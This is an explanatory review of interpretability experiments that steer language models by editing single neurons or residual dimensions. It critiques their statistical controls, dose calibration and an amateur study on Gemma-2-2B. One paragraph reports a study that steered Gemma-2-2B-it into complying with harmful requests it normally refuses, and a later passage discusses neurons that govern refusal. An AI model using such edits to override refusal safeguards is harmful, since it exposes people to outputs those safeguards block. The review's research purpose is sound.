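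Picking the best of many tries inflates a score even when no setting has a real effect. With 50 questions, one answer is worth 2 points. If each setting only shifted the score by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 would gain 3.1 points on average and the best of 50 would gain 4.5. Whole-dimension steering had 10 tries per subject and the selected dimensions had 50, so the selected dimensions would score 1.4 points higher on average through luck alone. The reported difference in Gemma-2-2B-it is 1.6. The true inflation is smaller, because neighbouring strengths give mostly the same answers and so the settings aren't independent. But the design can't rule out that it accounts for much of the advantage.

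An additional analysis in the study uses the same number of dimensions for every subject, which makes the comparison fairer. The gain from steering all dimensions stays at 1.51 points, which implies that the strength was still tuned for each subject, so both methods now have ten tries. Steering the selected set gains 1.47 points with 100 dimensions, slightly less than steering all of them, and 2.07 points with 500. The remaining advantage of 0.56 points is about 16 of the 2,850 evaluation questions, and 500 was the best of the five set sizes.

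The MMLU experiment also lacks a control with random dimensions. Keeping only some entries of v makes the edit smaller at any given strength, and a smaller edit may do less harm. In formal logic, for example, steering all dimensions lowered the score by 8 points, while steering 500 selected dimensions lowered it by 2. Steering 500 random dimensions, with the edit rescaled to the same length as the selected one, would show whether the choice of dimensions matters.

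Roh and colleagues tested random dimensions in a separate experiment, which steered Gemma-2-2B-it towards complying with harmful requests that it normally refuses. At their best settings, steering the selected dimensions succeeded on 92% of 50 held-out requests, steering all dimensions on 84%, and steering random dimensions on fewer than 60%. The first two results differ by four requests. Random dimensions did much worse, but they matched the selected ones in number and not in magnitude. Ordinary dimensions probably differ less in absolute terms between compliance and refusal, so steering them at the same strength would produce a smaller edit. Neither experiment steered equally large dimensions chosen for an unrelated subject, which would test the claim most directly.

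Even if the advantage survived all these controls, it would belong to a group of dimensions, not to any single one. Roh and colleagues zeroed dimensions one at a time, but their steering experiments changed at least 100 at once and as many as 500, more than a fifth of the residual stream.

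## Steering a single neuron: when it works and how strongly to push

Experiments on MLP neurons have come closer than Roh and colleagues did to controlling a behaviour with a single unit. One of these studies also includes a theory of how large the edit should be. Part of that theory is geometric and applies to residual dimensions too.

### A neuron that turns capitals into states

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta chat model, 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

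Arora and colleagues used an attribution method called RelP to look for the neurons involved. RelP multiplies each neuron's value by a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if that value changed slightly. To calculate the gradient, RelP treats several nonlinear steps as constants, including the divisor in the normalisation and the attention weights, so that the neurons' contributions add up properly. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a high attribution score. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions made sense for the task and sorted them into six groups. In the group they named "say a capital", neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest attribution. Its description refers to the word "is" in text about state capitals.

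They then multiplied this neuron's value by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, on all 50 questions and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. On most questions, at least one multiplier changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

This is good evidence that the neuron matters for these questions. A multiplier between 0 and 2 changes the neuron's activation by no more than its normal value, so the edit is unlikely to work by overwhelming the model's other activations. The model also switched to a particular wrong answer, the intermediate step of the reasoning, as expected if the neuron helps turn a state into its capital. The group came from the Dallas question, so the other questions test the neuron on cities that weren't used to define its role.

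The questions all follow the same pattern, though, and Arora and colleagues scaled only this neuron across the whole set. On the Dallas question they also scaled each of the six groups, by factors between −4 and 4, and every group except "state" changed the top answer. But that test covered only one question and scaled whole groups, not single neurons. The state may often be the model's second most likely answer, in which case anything that weakens the capital would bring the state to the top. Random neurons would be too easy a control, because most contribute almost nothing to the answer. A fairer control would scale single neurons with equally high attribution from other groups, on all 50 questions.

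### A neuron that moves buy and sell decisions

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, used one neuron to adjust how readily a model recommends buying a stock. They tested five models on 427 stocks. Each prompt named a company and gave equal numbers of matched positive and negative news items in random order. The model had to choose "buy" or "sell". The outcome is a score,

$$\pi=\frac{\text{buys}-\text{sells}}{\text{buys}+\text{sells}},$$

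which is 1 if the model always buys, −1 if it always sells and 0 if it does each equally often.

To find a neuron, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each neuron shifts the difference between the "buy" and "sell" logits, and kept the neurons with the largest effect. They then split the stocks into two halves. On the first half, they worked out how much to add to each candidate neuron to reach a series of target scores. On the second half, they checked whether the same amounts reached the same targets, and they chose the neuron with the smallest error. Each model has its own neuron, and the edit adds a constant to it at every token in both the prompt and the answer.

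In all five models, the score rose or fell steadily as the added amount increased. The table shows the edit that brought each model closest to neutral.

| Model | Score before | Added to the neuron | Score after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | −11.44 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | −4.43 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +0.095 | +3.55 | +0.010 | 21.1% |
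| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.029 | 0 | −0.029 | 0% |

Gemma and Mistral were already neutral, but adding to their neurons could still push them almost all the way to constant buying or selling.

The most informative test varied the evidence from four negative items to four positive ones. In Qwen3-8B, the edit moved the model's threshold for switching from selling to buying, but the model responded about as steeply to the evidence as before, so the edit didn't simply make it ignore what it had read. The shift was modest. If the evidence scale runs from −1 to 1, as seems likely, the threshold moved by 0.37, less than the 0.5 change from replacing one negative item with a positive one. Decisions are easiest to tip when the evidence is balanced, so the large swings in the score on balanced prompts make the neuron look more powerful than it is.

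Park and colleagues compared the edit with three changes to the prompt: telling the model about its bias, giving it the role of an impartial analyst, and hiding the company's name. The edit came closest to neutral in four of the five models, but in two of those four it left the activation unchanged. Two methods that add whole vectors to the residual stream could move the score over similarly wide ranges. Park and colleagues did not test randomly chosen neurons, so there is less evidence that this neuron is special than that editing it works. In Qwen3-8B, four other candidates had errors of 0.05 to 0.11 from the targets, compared with 0.04 for the winner.

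Side effects on seven standard tests were small. The largest drop was 1.6 percentage points, and no drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The one notable rise was on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Qwen3-8B gained 1.6, 2.6 and 4.0 points on it as the edit pushed the model further towards selling. A neuron that affected only investment decisions would not do that, so the label "investment neuron" is too narrow. The neuron may make the model more sceptical in general.

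The right steering strength also depended on the task, even for the same neuron in the same model. Qwen3-8B needed −11.44 to become neutral on the short prompts, but −34.42 when it acted as a research agent that searched a company's earnings call before deciding. Matching the effect of an instruction to be pessimistic took −42.34. That edit kept its effect as the context grew from about 550 to 16,000 tokens, while the written instruction's effect faded.

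### Measuring the dose in budgets

Whether −42.34 is a large edit depends on the length of the neuron's output vector v and on that of the residual vector r. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, combines the two lengths into a budget B and expresses the dose t, the amount added to the neuron, as a fraction of it:

$$B=\frac{\|r\|}{\|v\|},\qquad g=\frac{t}{B}$$

At g = 1, the edit has the same length as the residual vector. If r has length 60 and v has length 2, the budget is 30, and adding 15 to the neuron gives g = 0.5.

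Because of normalisation, what later layers mainly see is the new direction of the residual vector. Liu measures it by the alignment, the cosine similarity between the edited vector and v, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. Since r and v are usually nearly perpendicular, r and the added vector tv form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the edited vector is its long side. The alignment is the length of tv divided by the length of the long side:

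$$\text{alignment}=\frac{t\|v\|}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2+t^2\|v\|^2}}=\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

A dose of 0.31 budgets gives an alignment of 0.30, one budget gives 0.71, and 1.5 budgets give 0.83. Beyond that, the alignment rises slowly towards 1 because almost nothing of the original vector is left to displace. Measurements in six models matched this curve to two decimal places, which confirms that the two vectors start out nearly perpendicular but doesn't show how steering affects behaviour.

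Liu's claim about behaviour involves two thresholds. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour flips, and the ceiling is the alignment at which the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical. A neuron can control a behaviour if its trigger lies below its ceiling. Liu acknowledges that this is nearly true by definition, because "control" here means that the behaviour flips while the text is still coherent. The claim is useful only if one can work out the thresholds before running the experiment.

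This works roughly for the ceiling. Liu pushed randomly chosen neurons until the output collapsed, meaning that fewer than 30% of its adjacent word pairs were distinct. In seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, each model's average collapse point was between 1.4 and 1.8 budgets. Individual neurons in the Qwen and Llama models varied by about a third around their model's average. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, which collapsed at 0.31 budgets.

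Liu's explanation for Gemma, which connects with the earlier evidence on outliers, is that nearly all the length of its residual vector comes from a single dimension. The budget is therefore large even though the rest of the vector, which the model presumably uses for most of its computation, is short. The published figures fit this explanation. Liu's measure of concentration, the participation ratio, is about 1.1 for Gemma. On the usual definition of that ratio, one dimension would supply about 95% of the sum of squares, and the other dimensions together would be about 0.22 times as long as the whole vector. A dose of 0.31 budgets is then 1.4 times as long as those other dimensions together, which is close to where the other models collapse. Total length is evidently the wrong unit for measuring a dose when one dimension dominates it.

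Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Raising one neuron's activation therefore rescales the other neurons' contributions, and its own effect can't grow without limit. This makes editing a neuron different from adding its output vector directly to the stream. Liu set each of four neurons in Gemma-3-4B to values as extreme as ±80 and never got an alignment above 0.19, while adding those neurons' output vectors directly reached 0.9.

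### A language switch and an arithmetic switch

Two of Liu's neurons show the thresholds clearly. The first, number 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, makes the model answer English prompts in Chinese. The switch happens at an alignment of about 0.32, and the text stays coherent until about 0.84. Between those values, the switch worked on all 12 test prompts. The second, number 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, makes the model multiply when it should add, so it answers a prompt such as "3 + 4 =" with 12. This switch starts at an alignment of about 0.3, and the text again stays coherent until about 0.84. A program can check both outcomes without human judgment.

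These windows run from about 0.3 to 1.5 budgets. An experimenter who tries only 2 budgets would conclude that the neuron just breaks the model, and one who tries only 0.1 would conclude that it does nothing.

The controls are better than in the two previous studies. For each of the two neurons, Liu pushed ten random neurons from the same layer with similar budgets, so that the edits were equally large relative to the residual vector. None produced Chinese or multiplication at any dose. The model kept writing fluent English and adding correctly, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit and not only on its size. Ten neurons per layer are too few to show that the two neurons are unique, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar neurons that would also work runs up to 28%.

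The effects also persisted with prompts designed to prevent them. Steering the language neuron made the model answer in Chinese even when it was instructed to answer only in English, and steering the arithmetic neuron made it give products even after worked examples of addition. Steering seven random neurons with matched budgets flipped neither behaviour in these conditions.

At most doses in its window, the language neuron changes the first token of the answer, but the arithmetic neuron produced no product within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses. A product first appeared when Liu read eight tokens. Measuring only the next-token logits, the most common outcome measure, would have missed it. The trigger value also depends on the length of the text. At an alignment of 0.28 the language switched immediately, but at 0.20 the switch took 96 tokens to appear on half of the prompts, so a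 trigger value means little without the number of tokens checked for the change.

The effects also differ after the edit stops. The model mostly goes back to adding, but it usually continues in Chinese. Liu attributed the continued Chinese to the text already in the context, because the model, given a Chinese opening and no edit, stayed in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

Liu couldn't find such a neuron for every behaviour. None of the 1,200 neurons tested in Llama turned ordinary answers into JSON, a structured data format. Liu then scored 57,344 neurons by how much they raised the logit of an opening bracket, and tested the top 24 in each of four layers. Some produced brackets, but none produced valid JSON on most prompts.

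Liu also looked for a neuron that would reverse the order in which the model sorts a list. The best candidates succeeded on 2 of 12 lists, the only two that began with their largest number. Many different neurons had the same effect on those two lists. If Liu had tested only those lists, the result would have looked like a neuron for descending order.

### How well the theory predicts

Liu also made predictions for 15 more neurons before testing them. All 15 neurons affect whether a model refuses a request, so the test doesn't cover language or arithmetic. The neurons were new, but they came from five models Liu had already used to study collapse.

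The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), or by about 0.07 excluding the last fifth of the layers. Liu also predicted whether each neuron could control the behaviour at all, and got 11 of 15 right. Liu points out that answering "yes" every time would have got 10 right, so the theory barely improved on that baseline.

The published table allows a tougher comparison for the ceilings too. Guessing 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for every Gemma neuron (the alignments at 1.5 and 0.31 budgets) again gives an average error of 0.14. The same crude approach to the yes-or-no question, answering "no" for the two Gemma neurons and "yes" for the other 13, gets 12 of the 15 right.

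These guesses do use Liu's framework, since an alignment of 0.83 corresponds to very different raw doses in different neurons. So the test supports using the budget as a unit for doses, at least within familiar models and away from the last layers. But it gives no evidence that the theory can predict differences between neurons within a model family. The theory's predictions of triggers are even worse. Liu expected a trigger of 0.45 for nearly every neuron, but the measured triggers ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. For now, one has to find the trigger by trying a series of doses.

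### Attribution is not control

The language and arithmetic neurons rank very low under the usual method for finding important neurons. Liu ranked neurons by the gradient of the next-token margin, which measures how much an extremely small push to a neuron would change that margin. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few per cent, and the arithmetic neuron ranked last in a pool of 61 candidates.

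The gradient at zero describes how a neuron responds to a very small push, and its response to a larger push can be quite different. Suppose a push of size g changes the margin by 2g for neuron A and by 12g² for neuron B. At g = 0.01 the changes are 0.02 and 0.0012, so A looks far more important. At g = 0.5 the changes are 1 and 3, but a ranking by gradient would still put B last because its gradient at zero is exactly zero.

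Liu argues that neurons of type B exist because they write in directions with little direct effect on the answer, which later layers amplify. This can't fully explain them, because a gradient calculated through the later layers already includes their response to a tiny push. The amplification must also be nonlinear, weak for small pushes and strong for larger ones. For the arithmetic neuron, a gradient for the next token also measures the wrong thing, because the product appears only after several tokens.

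The gradient also tends to be larger for neurons with long output vectors, because the same small change in their value moves the residual stream further. Those neurons have small budgets, so steering them causes collapse at lower raw doses. Giving every neuron at the top of a gradient ranking the same raw dose will therefore often cause collapse.

But gradients can find neurons that work. Arora and colleagues found the capital neuron with a gradient-based method. Park and colleagues used gradients to draw up a shortlist, then chose among the candidates by measuring what real doses did. Liu criticizes only simple next-token gradients, not more elaborate methods.

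Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate what a neuron contributes on a given prompt from what it could do if pushed. Attribution measures the first. RelP multiplies the gradient by the neuron's value, so an inactive neuron scores zero even if pushing it would have a large effect, and zero is the correct measure of its contribution. A neuron that switches the output to Chinese probably contributes very little while the model is answering in English, and removing it would change nothing. The capital neuron is active on the questions in the experiment, so turning it down tests a role it plays there. Pushing the language neuron to 0.3 budgets shows what the model can be made to do, which is weaker evidence of how it normally works.

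Liu looks for candidate neurons without using gradients, by running two contrasting kinds of prompt through the model and ranking neurons by how much their values differ between them. Liu then tests the top candidates over a range of doses, and many of them fail.

### The same geometry for one dimension

The direction of a single dimension has length 1, so its budget equals the length of the residual vector. In the earlier example of a vector with 2,048 entries of size 1, that length is about 45.

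| Added to one dimension | Dose in budgets | Alignment with that axis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 68 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 450 | 10 | 0.995 |

If the thresholds for the language and arithmetic neurons held for this dimension, adding 5 would do too little, adding 14 would be about enough to flip a behaviour and adding 68 would make the text collapse. The table is a geometric calculation that restates the earlier normalisation arithmetic in different units. Liu's experiments don't test whether the thresholds carry over to this dimension, because they only steer along the output vectors of MLP neurons. Liu expects the framework to hold for any direction but leaves the tests to future work.

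There are several reasons to doubt that the thresholds carry over. The formula assumes that the residual vector starts out perpendicular to the edit, which is false for an outlier dimension. With a starting alignment of c, the exact result is

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{c+g}{\sqrt{1+2cg+g^2}}$$

In the example vector with one entry raised to 46, that dimension has an alignment of 0.71 before any edit. A trigger of 0.3 therefore makes no sense there, and the obvious experiment would be to lower the value.

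An outlier, as in Gemma, also makes the vector's total length a misleading guide to how strongly to push any other dimension. If one entry of a vector of length 45 is 43, all the others together have a length of only about 13. Adding 14 to an ordinary dimension is then a push of about a third of the total length, but it exceeds the combined length of every entry except the outlier.

Because the learned gains differ from entry to entry, the effect of editing a single dimension depends on that dimension's gain. If the gain is a tenth of the usual size, the block receives a tenth of the dose. Two dimensions with the same budget could therefore need very different doses, and the right dose could change from layer to layer. Neurons are hardly affected, because their output vectors are spread over hundreds of dimensions and the differences in gain largely average out.

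The biggest uncertainty is whether a typical dimension has a trigger. Training shapes a neuron's output vector as a unit, so some of these vectors plausibly point towards something later layers respond to. The rotation argument gives no reason to expect the same of an arbitrary axis. Arora and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs when all other units in the same kind of representation are set to their means. When the units were individual dimensions of the MLP blocks' outputs, the sets had to be about 100 times as large as when they were neurons. The information the model uses for this task is therefore much more spread out over dimensions than over neurons, which makes a single dimension a less promising target for steering.

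One could test this directly by editing a dimension at doses from 0.1 to 2 budgets in small steps, with both signs, and letting the model write at least a few dozen tokens each time. Repeating the test along randomly rotated axes would show whether a flip at, say, 0.3 budgets is specific to that dimension. One could also include the output vectors of a few neurons known to steer behaviour, scaled to the same length. If those flip their behaviours and the dimension doesn't, the null result is due to the dimension rather than the procedure.

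## An amateur study of single neurons in Gemma-2-2B

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a LessWrong forum post, describes one person's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model without chat training. The work took roughly 20 hours over eight days and was part of an application to join Neel Nanda's group in the research programme MATS. Nanda co-wrote the patching guide cited above. The experiments edit MLP neurons rather than residual dimensions. The post describes its steps, failures and controls in enough detail for readers to check the conclusions against them.

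### From reading neurons to ranking them

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders because their features are inactive on most text, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. The author wanted to know how much one can learn about a model without them. The author first ran the model on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and on five related prompts, such as "A city in Texas, USA, is Dallas", and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons, or 239,616 in total. Most neurons responded to many tokens, with no obvious pattern.

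The author therefore decided to look for influential neurons first and interpret them afterwards. The method needs two prompts that differ only in the city. The Dallas prompt leads to "Austin", and the same prompt with "San Francisco" leads to "Sacramento". For each neuron i, with value a, one calculates

$$\delta_i = a_i^{\text{San Francisco}} - a_i^{\text{Dallas}}, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial\,(\text{logit}_{\text{Sacramento}} - \text{logit}_{\text{Austin}})}{\partial a_i}$$

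where the gradient g comes from the run on the Dallas prompt. The product δg estimates how much the margin would change if the neuron took its San Francisco value during the Dallas run. If the neuron's value is 2 higher on the San Francisco prompt and each unit adds 0.5 logits to the margin, the predicted gain is 1 logit. The author ranked neurons by this product, then patched the best ones by adding αδ to each. At α = 1, the patch copies the San Francisco value exactly.

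### Copying values from the San Francisco prompt

Nine attempts with other approaches failed before one worked. That one patched layer 19, which the author chose by feel from earlier results. In the unedited Dallas run, Austin had a probability of 33.5% and Sacramento 0.07%, a gap of 6.15 logits. The patch raised Sacramento's logit by 5.7 and its probability to 15.4%, and left Austin's logit almost unchanged. Austin remained ahead by 0.43 logits. (The post gives Sacramento's new rank as 1, evidently counting from zero.)

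Sacramento's logit rose and Austin's did not fall, so general damage can't explain the result. But the published numbers imply a side effect. A gap of 0.43 logits puts Austin's new probability at about 24%. Since Austin's logit was unchanged, its probability could fall that far only if other tokens gained. Sacramento accounts for only about half of the necessary gain, so the remaining tokens must have risen too, by about a quarter of a logit on average, weighted by probability.

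The post's summary attributes the whole 5.7-logit effect to one neuron, number 270 in layer 19. According to the detailed account, the patch changed several neurons in that layer at several token positions, and neuron 270 supplied 70% to 80% of the predicted effect of 7.70 logits. That prediction was about 35% higher than the measured effect. If it was too high by the same proportion for every neuron, patching neuron 270 alone would raise the margin by 4.0 to 4.6 logits. That would still be a large effect for one neuron out of 239,616, but the post doesn't report a run that patches only this neuron.

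Such a run would also clear up an inconsistency. The post attributes 88% of the effect to the last token, "is", but says that patching several positions worked about 5.5 times as well as patching one. These figures are hard to reconcile if that one position was the last token.

The author next patched neurons in several layers at once, but only at the last token. Five neurons from layers 18 to 25 were enough to make Sacramento the top answer. Successful runs shifted the margin by 7.1 to 7.4 logits, more than the 6.1 needed. Neurons from layers 0 to 8 had almost no effect, and those from layers 9 to 17 closed only part of the gap. The effect grew as α rose from 0.25 to 1 and then levelled off, as expected from the limits on dose described above.

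Nine of 12 runs changed the answer, which the author takes as a sign of stability. The runs differed in settings such as the number of neurons and the range of layers, but all used the same two prompts. They show that the flip doesn't depend on one particular setting, but they don't test whether it occurs with other prompts, such as ones about Denver or Miami.

### A neuron with a much smaller effect

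The author chose neuron 3428 in layer 18, which had not ranked highly for "Austin", because its values were among the most negative, especially at an "is" just before the name of a state or capital. The author guessed that the neuron helps the model produce that name. A negative value can raise a token's logit if the neuron's output vector points away from that token, because the two minus signs cancel.

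Edits to this neuron at the last token had small effects that depended on the rival answer. Setting it to zero cut the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" by 0.13 to 0.14 logits, but increased the lead over "Sacramento" and slightly increased the lead over "Texas". The author then compared "Austin" with "the", the second most likely token. Adding between 0.25 and 2 to the neuron increased the lead of "Austin" by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits, while setting the neuron to zero or making large changes in either direction reduced the lead.

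The author concludes that the neuron helps the model choose a specific name over a generic word, but only within a narrow range of values. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. If the neuron's negative value favours Austin, small positive additions should weaken that preference, but here they strengthened it. A change of 0.15 logits also alters the odds between two tokens by only 16%, and the author chose "the" as the comparison after trying several other tokens. The author would need to repeat the same series of edits on a few dozen other neurons from layer 18 to tell whether such a curve is unusual.

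Rounding could also matter for effects this small. The post gives the unedited margin between Sacramento and Austin as −6.15 in one experiment and −6.125 in another, and many of its later figures match multiples of 1/16 of a logit. Some runs may have used a low-precision number format such as bfloat16, in which logits between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. If the tests of neuron 3428 used bfloat16, an effect of 0.13 could be a single rounding step.

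### Would random neurons do the same?

One commenter on the post asked why any of this should be surprising. The commenter argued that even if the neurons were random, one could find a small set with a large effect, especially by sorting them by gradient. The commenter suggested making a specific claim, of the form "neuron X does thing Y", that would surprise other researchers.

The author replied that the ranking uses δ as well as the gradient, which filters out neurons that have a strong influence but don't respond to the change of city. Many neurons have a large gradient but a tiny δ, many others have the reverse, and both kinds fail to transfer the answer. The author is also surprised that the top-ranked neurons are easier to interpret than most.

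The commenter is right about the size of the effect, and the first part of the reply strengthens the objection. The product δg is the first-order estimate of the patch's effect, so sorting neurons by it ranks them by expected success even more directly than sorting by gradient does. A neuron with a tiny δ fails to transfer the answer because copying its value changes almost nothing, whatever the neuron represents.

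But the objection doesn't fully explain neuron 270. If the scores in layer 19 were products of random numbers, the largest would typically supply about 13% of the total for the top ten, not 70% or more. On this pair of prompts, the effect is concentrated in one neuron. That may not be surprising, because Arora and colleagues had already found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

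The claim about readability rests mainly on how sharply neurons peak. For each neuron, the author measured how many standard deviations its largest value in a prompt lay from its average over that prompt. This distance averaged 7.95 for the 100 top-ranked neurons and 4.13 for all neurons. The ranking probably causes part of this gap. A neuron needs a large δ to rank highly, so its value at the last token must differ a lot between the two prompts, and a neuron with one extreme value is more likely to meet that condition. The post reports a correlation of 0.39 between the size of δ and the height of the peak. Comparing the top 100 with neurons that have an equally large δ but a small gradient would show whether influence is linked to sharper peaks apart from the effect of δ. The top 100 also have a standard deviation of 11.62, which suggests that a few extreme neurons raise the mean, so medians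 would be more informative.

A sharp peak may not be meaningful either. The post's best example is neuron 1330 in layer 20, which peaks at "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" in different prompts and again at the final "is". The author interprets this to mean that the neuron helps the model say "Austin". But all six prompts are about Texas, so the neuron might respond to any place name. Prompts about Denver and Colorado would distinguish between these two explanations.

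*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses the commenter's worry in more general terms. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that showed a dead salmon pictures of people and, using the standard analyses of the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper notes that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. One could run the Dallas procedure on an untrained copy of Gemma-2-2B. Any gap between Austin and Sacramento in that copy would be an accident of its weights, so if five neurons can reverse that gap too, such a flip is not evidence of geographical knowledge.

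### What selection does to the numbers

A neuron's score on one pair of prompts contains almost no measurement error, since running the model again gives the same score. The larger uncertainty is how well the score carries over to another pair. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the mean. If the scores on two pairs have a correlation ρ across neurons, a neuron that scores s on one pair will score ρs on the other, on average. A neuron that scores 4.6 on the first pair will therefore average about 1.4 on the second if ρ = 0.3, and 0 if ρ = 0, in which case its high score was an accident of the prompts.

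The example score of 4.6 is the expected maximum of 239,616 draws from a bell curve, compared with about 3.4 for the 2,048 dimensions in the earlier example. If each neuron were tested separately at the usual 5% level, about 12,000 would pass by chance. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% would require a threshold of about 5.2 standard deviations.

Even that threshold would be too low here because δg is a product. Multiplying two independent, normally distributed numbers gives a distribution with much longer tails, in which most values are close to zero and a few are very large. The expected maximum of 239,616 such products is nearly 11 standard deviations, so a neuron could be an extreme outlier in the ranking and still have no stable role.

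The same arithmetic makes random neurons a weak control. In the post's most striking comparison, patching the 100 top-ranked neurons shifts the margin by 11.06 logits, 221 times the 0.05 for random ones. This comparison uses a different pair of prompts instead of the capitals prompts, and the patch changes the first word of a reply from "How" to "Well". *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) analyses a similar comparison in simulations based on the mapped wiring of real brains. If researchers select the best-scoring simulations with real wiring and compare them with unselected simulations with other wiring, the selected group will score higher even when the wiring makes no difference. For uncorrelated scores with the same standard deviation σ, the average advantage is σλ, where λ is the mean of the selected top fraction of a standard bell curve. For the top 100 of 239,616 neurons, λ is about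 3.6.

With products of random numbers, the top 100 neurons would average about 6.8 standard deviations each, or 680 in total. The total for 100 random neurons would average zero, but a typical draw would be about 8 above or below that. If every neuron's real effect equalled its predicted one, noise alone would therefore give a typical ratio of 85 between the two totals. About a quarter of random draws would give a ratio of 221 or more, because the total in the denominator would happen to be even closer to zero.

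The random neurons also received much smaller edits, because each one moved by its own δ and most neurons differ little between the two prompts. The author lists ablations of matched size as future work.

The study's other controls have similar problems. Patching in −δ instead of δ reversed the direction of the effect in all 12 runs, which the author considers extremely unlikely for a spurious result. But reversing a moderate edit reverses its first-order effect for any neuron with a nonzero gradient, whether or not the neuron is meaningful. Another control permuted the patch, which probably meant shuffling the δ values among the selected neurons. That would break the pairing that made every product positive, so the contributions would mostly cancel.

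In the most informative control, which took the values from the wrong source prompt, the effect was only moderately weaker. The author suggests that some of these neurons represent the relation between a city and its state's capital rather than one particular fact. That would make sense, but it also means that part of the push towards Sacramento doesn't depend on California, which weakens the author's claim that neuron 270 encodes information directly relevant to Sacramento.

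A better control would go through the same selection as the neurons, like the search over rotated axes described earlier. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* shows that comparing the best of K tries on each side is unbiased, because both maxima have the same distribution when there is no real difference. For layer 19, this would mean rotating the 9,216 neuron axes, ranking the new axes by δg and patching the best five. Rotation doesn't change the sum of all the products, only how concentrated it is in a few axes. The rotated axes would probably do much worse than the neurons, but the post doesn't include this test.

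It is also better to compare against several random sets than one. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which uses neuron values to detect a model's false statements, compares its selected neurons with 250 random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every set size. In another comparison, the neurons selected in Qwen never beat the random average. The study reads neurons without editing them, but a single random set could easily have hidden this difference.

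### Choosing on some prompts and testing on others

The simplest remedy is to split the prompts in half before looking at any neuron, then use one half to choose the neuron, layer, dose and rival answer, and the other only to measure the effect. If a neuron ranked highly because of the wording of one Dallas prompt, its effect will fall towards the average on the second half. The effect measured there is a fair estimate for prompts of that kind.

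*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this idea to leaderboards of language models, where the top model owes its place partly to quality and partly to luck. It ranks models on half of a benchmark's tasks, scores them on the other half, and repeats this over 200 random divisions. Repeating the division would help in a small neuron study too, because it shows how often the same neuron wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the same bias in randomised experiments and finds that the winner's advantage is most inflated when samples are small and the leading candidates are close, and hardly inflated when one is clearly better. Neuron 270 led by a wide margin, but only on one pair of prompts, so we don't know whether it is a clear winner across cities.

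The number of test prompts limits what one can conclude. If an edit works on 9 of 10 new prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 60% to 98% (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). With 90 successes out of 100, it narrows to between 83% and 94%. Ten prompts can show that an edit usually works but can't distinguish a fairly reliable edit from a nearly perfect one. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so ten rewordings of the Dallas question provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts.

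The author already had a larger set, the 50 US states, from an earlier project. That project took about 200 hours and swapped the states' capitals for one another in about 2,500 edits to learned sparse features. Twenty-five of the states could be used to choose neurons and the other 25 to test them.

An edit that works by favouring city names in general will also work on the test cities, even if the test uses separate prompts. Only controls matched for content can detect this.

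Repeating the selection from the written description is also worthwhile. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) did this for ten attention heads it had selected in a Qwen model. Following the described procedure recovered only 3 of the 10, because the original selection had used a different reference point and an earlier labelling method. Correcting the reference point alone recovered 7. The same study discarded two sets of runs because its edits had silently stopped being applied. This failure is easy to miss in a control, where the experimenter hopes to see an effect near zero. Printing the edited activation during the run is an easy way to catch it.

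### Other amateur work

Well-documented amateur experiments that edit one residual dimension in a model of up to about 3 billion parameters are hard to find. The closest write-ups use larger models, edit many units at once or don't edit anything.

jskim, in *I ran an fMRI on LLMs*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-4-12B represent ten categories, such as animals. The write-up refers to neurons but counts 3,584 of them, which is the width of the residual stream in the first two models, so these are probably residual dimensions. jskim looked for the units most selective for each category in two random halves of the test items, and the two lists had almost nothing in common (an overlap of 0.00 to 0.05). Removing the 20 most selective units changed the accuracy of category recognition by about as much as removing 20 random ones, which was close to zero. Removing a single direction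 spread over about 2,000 units caused a large drop.

The Gemma-2-2B study lacked a check like this split into halves, which gave a clear negative result here. Either half alone would have made each category seem to have its own specialised units. The result for the direction is less surprising. If the measure was a linear classifier, as the reported scores suggest, removing the direction that separates the categories would make it perform worse almost by definition.

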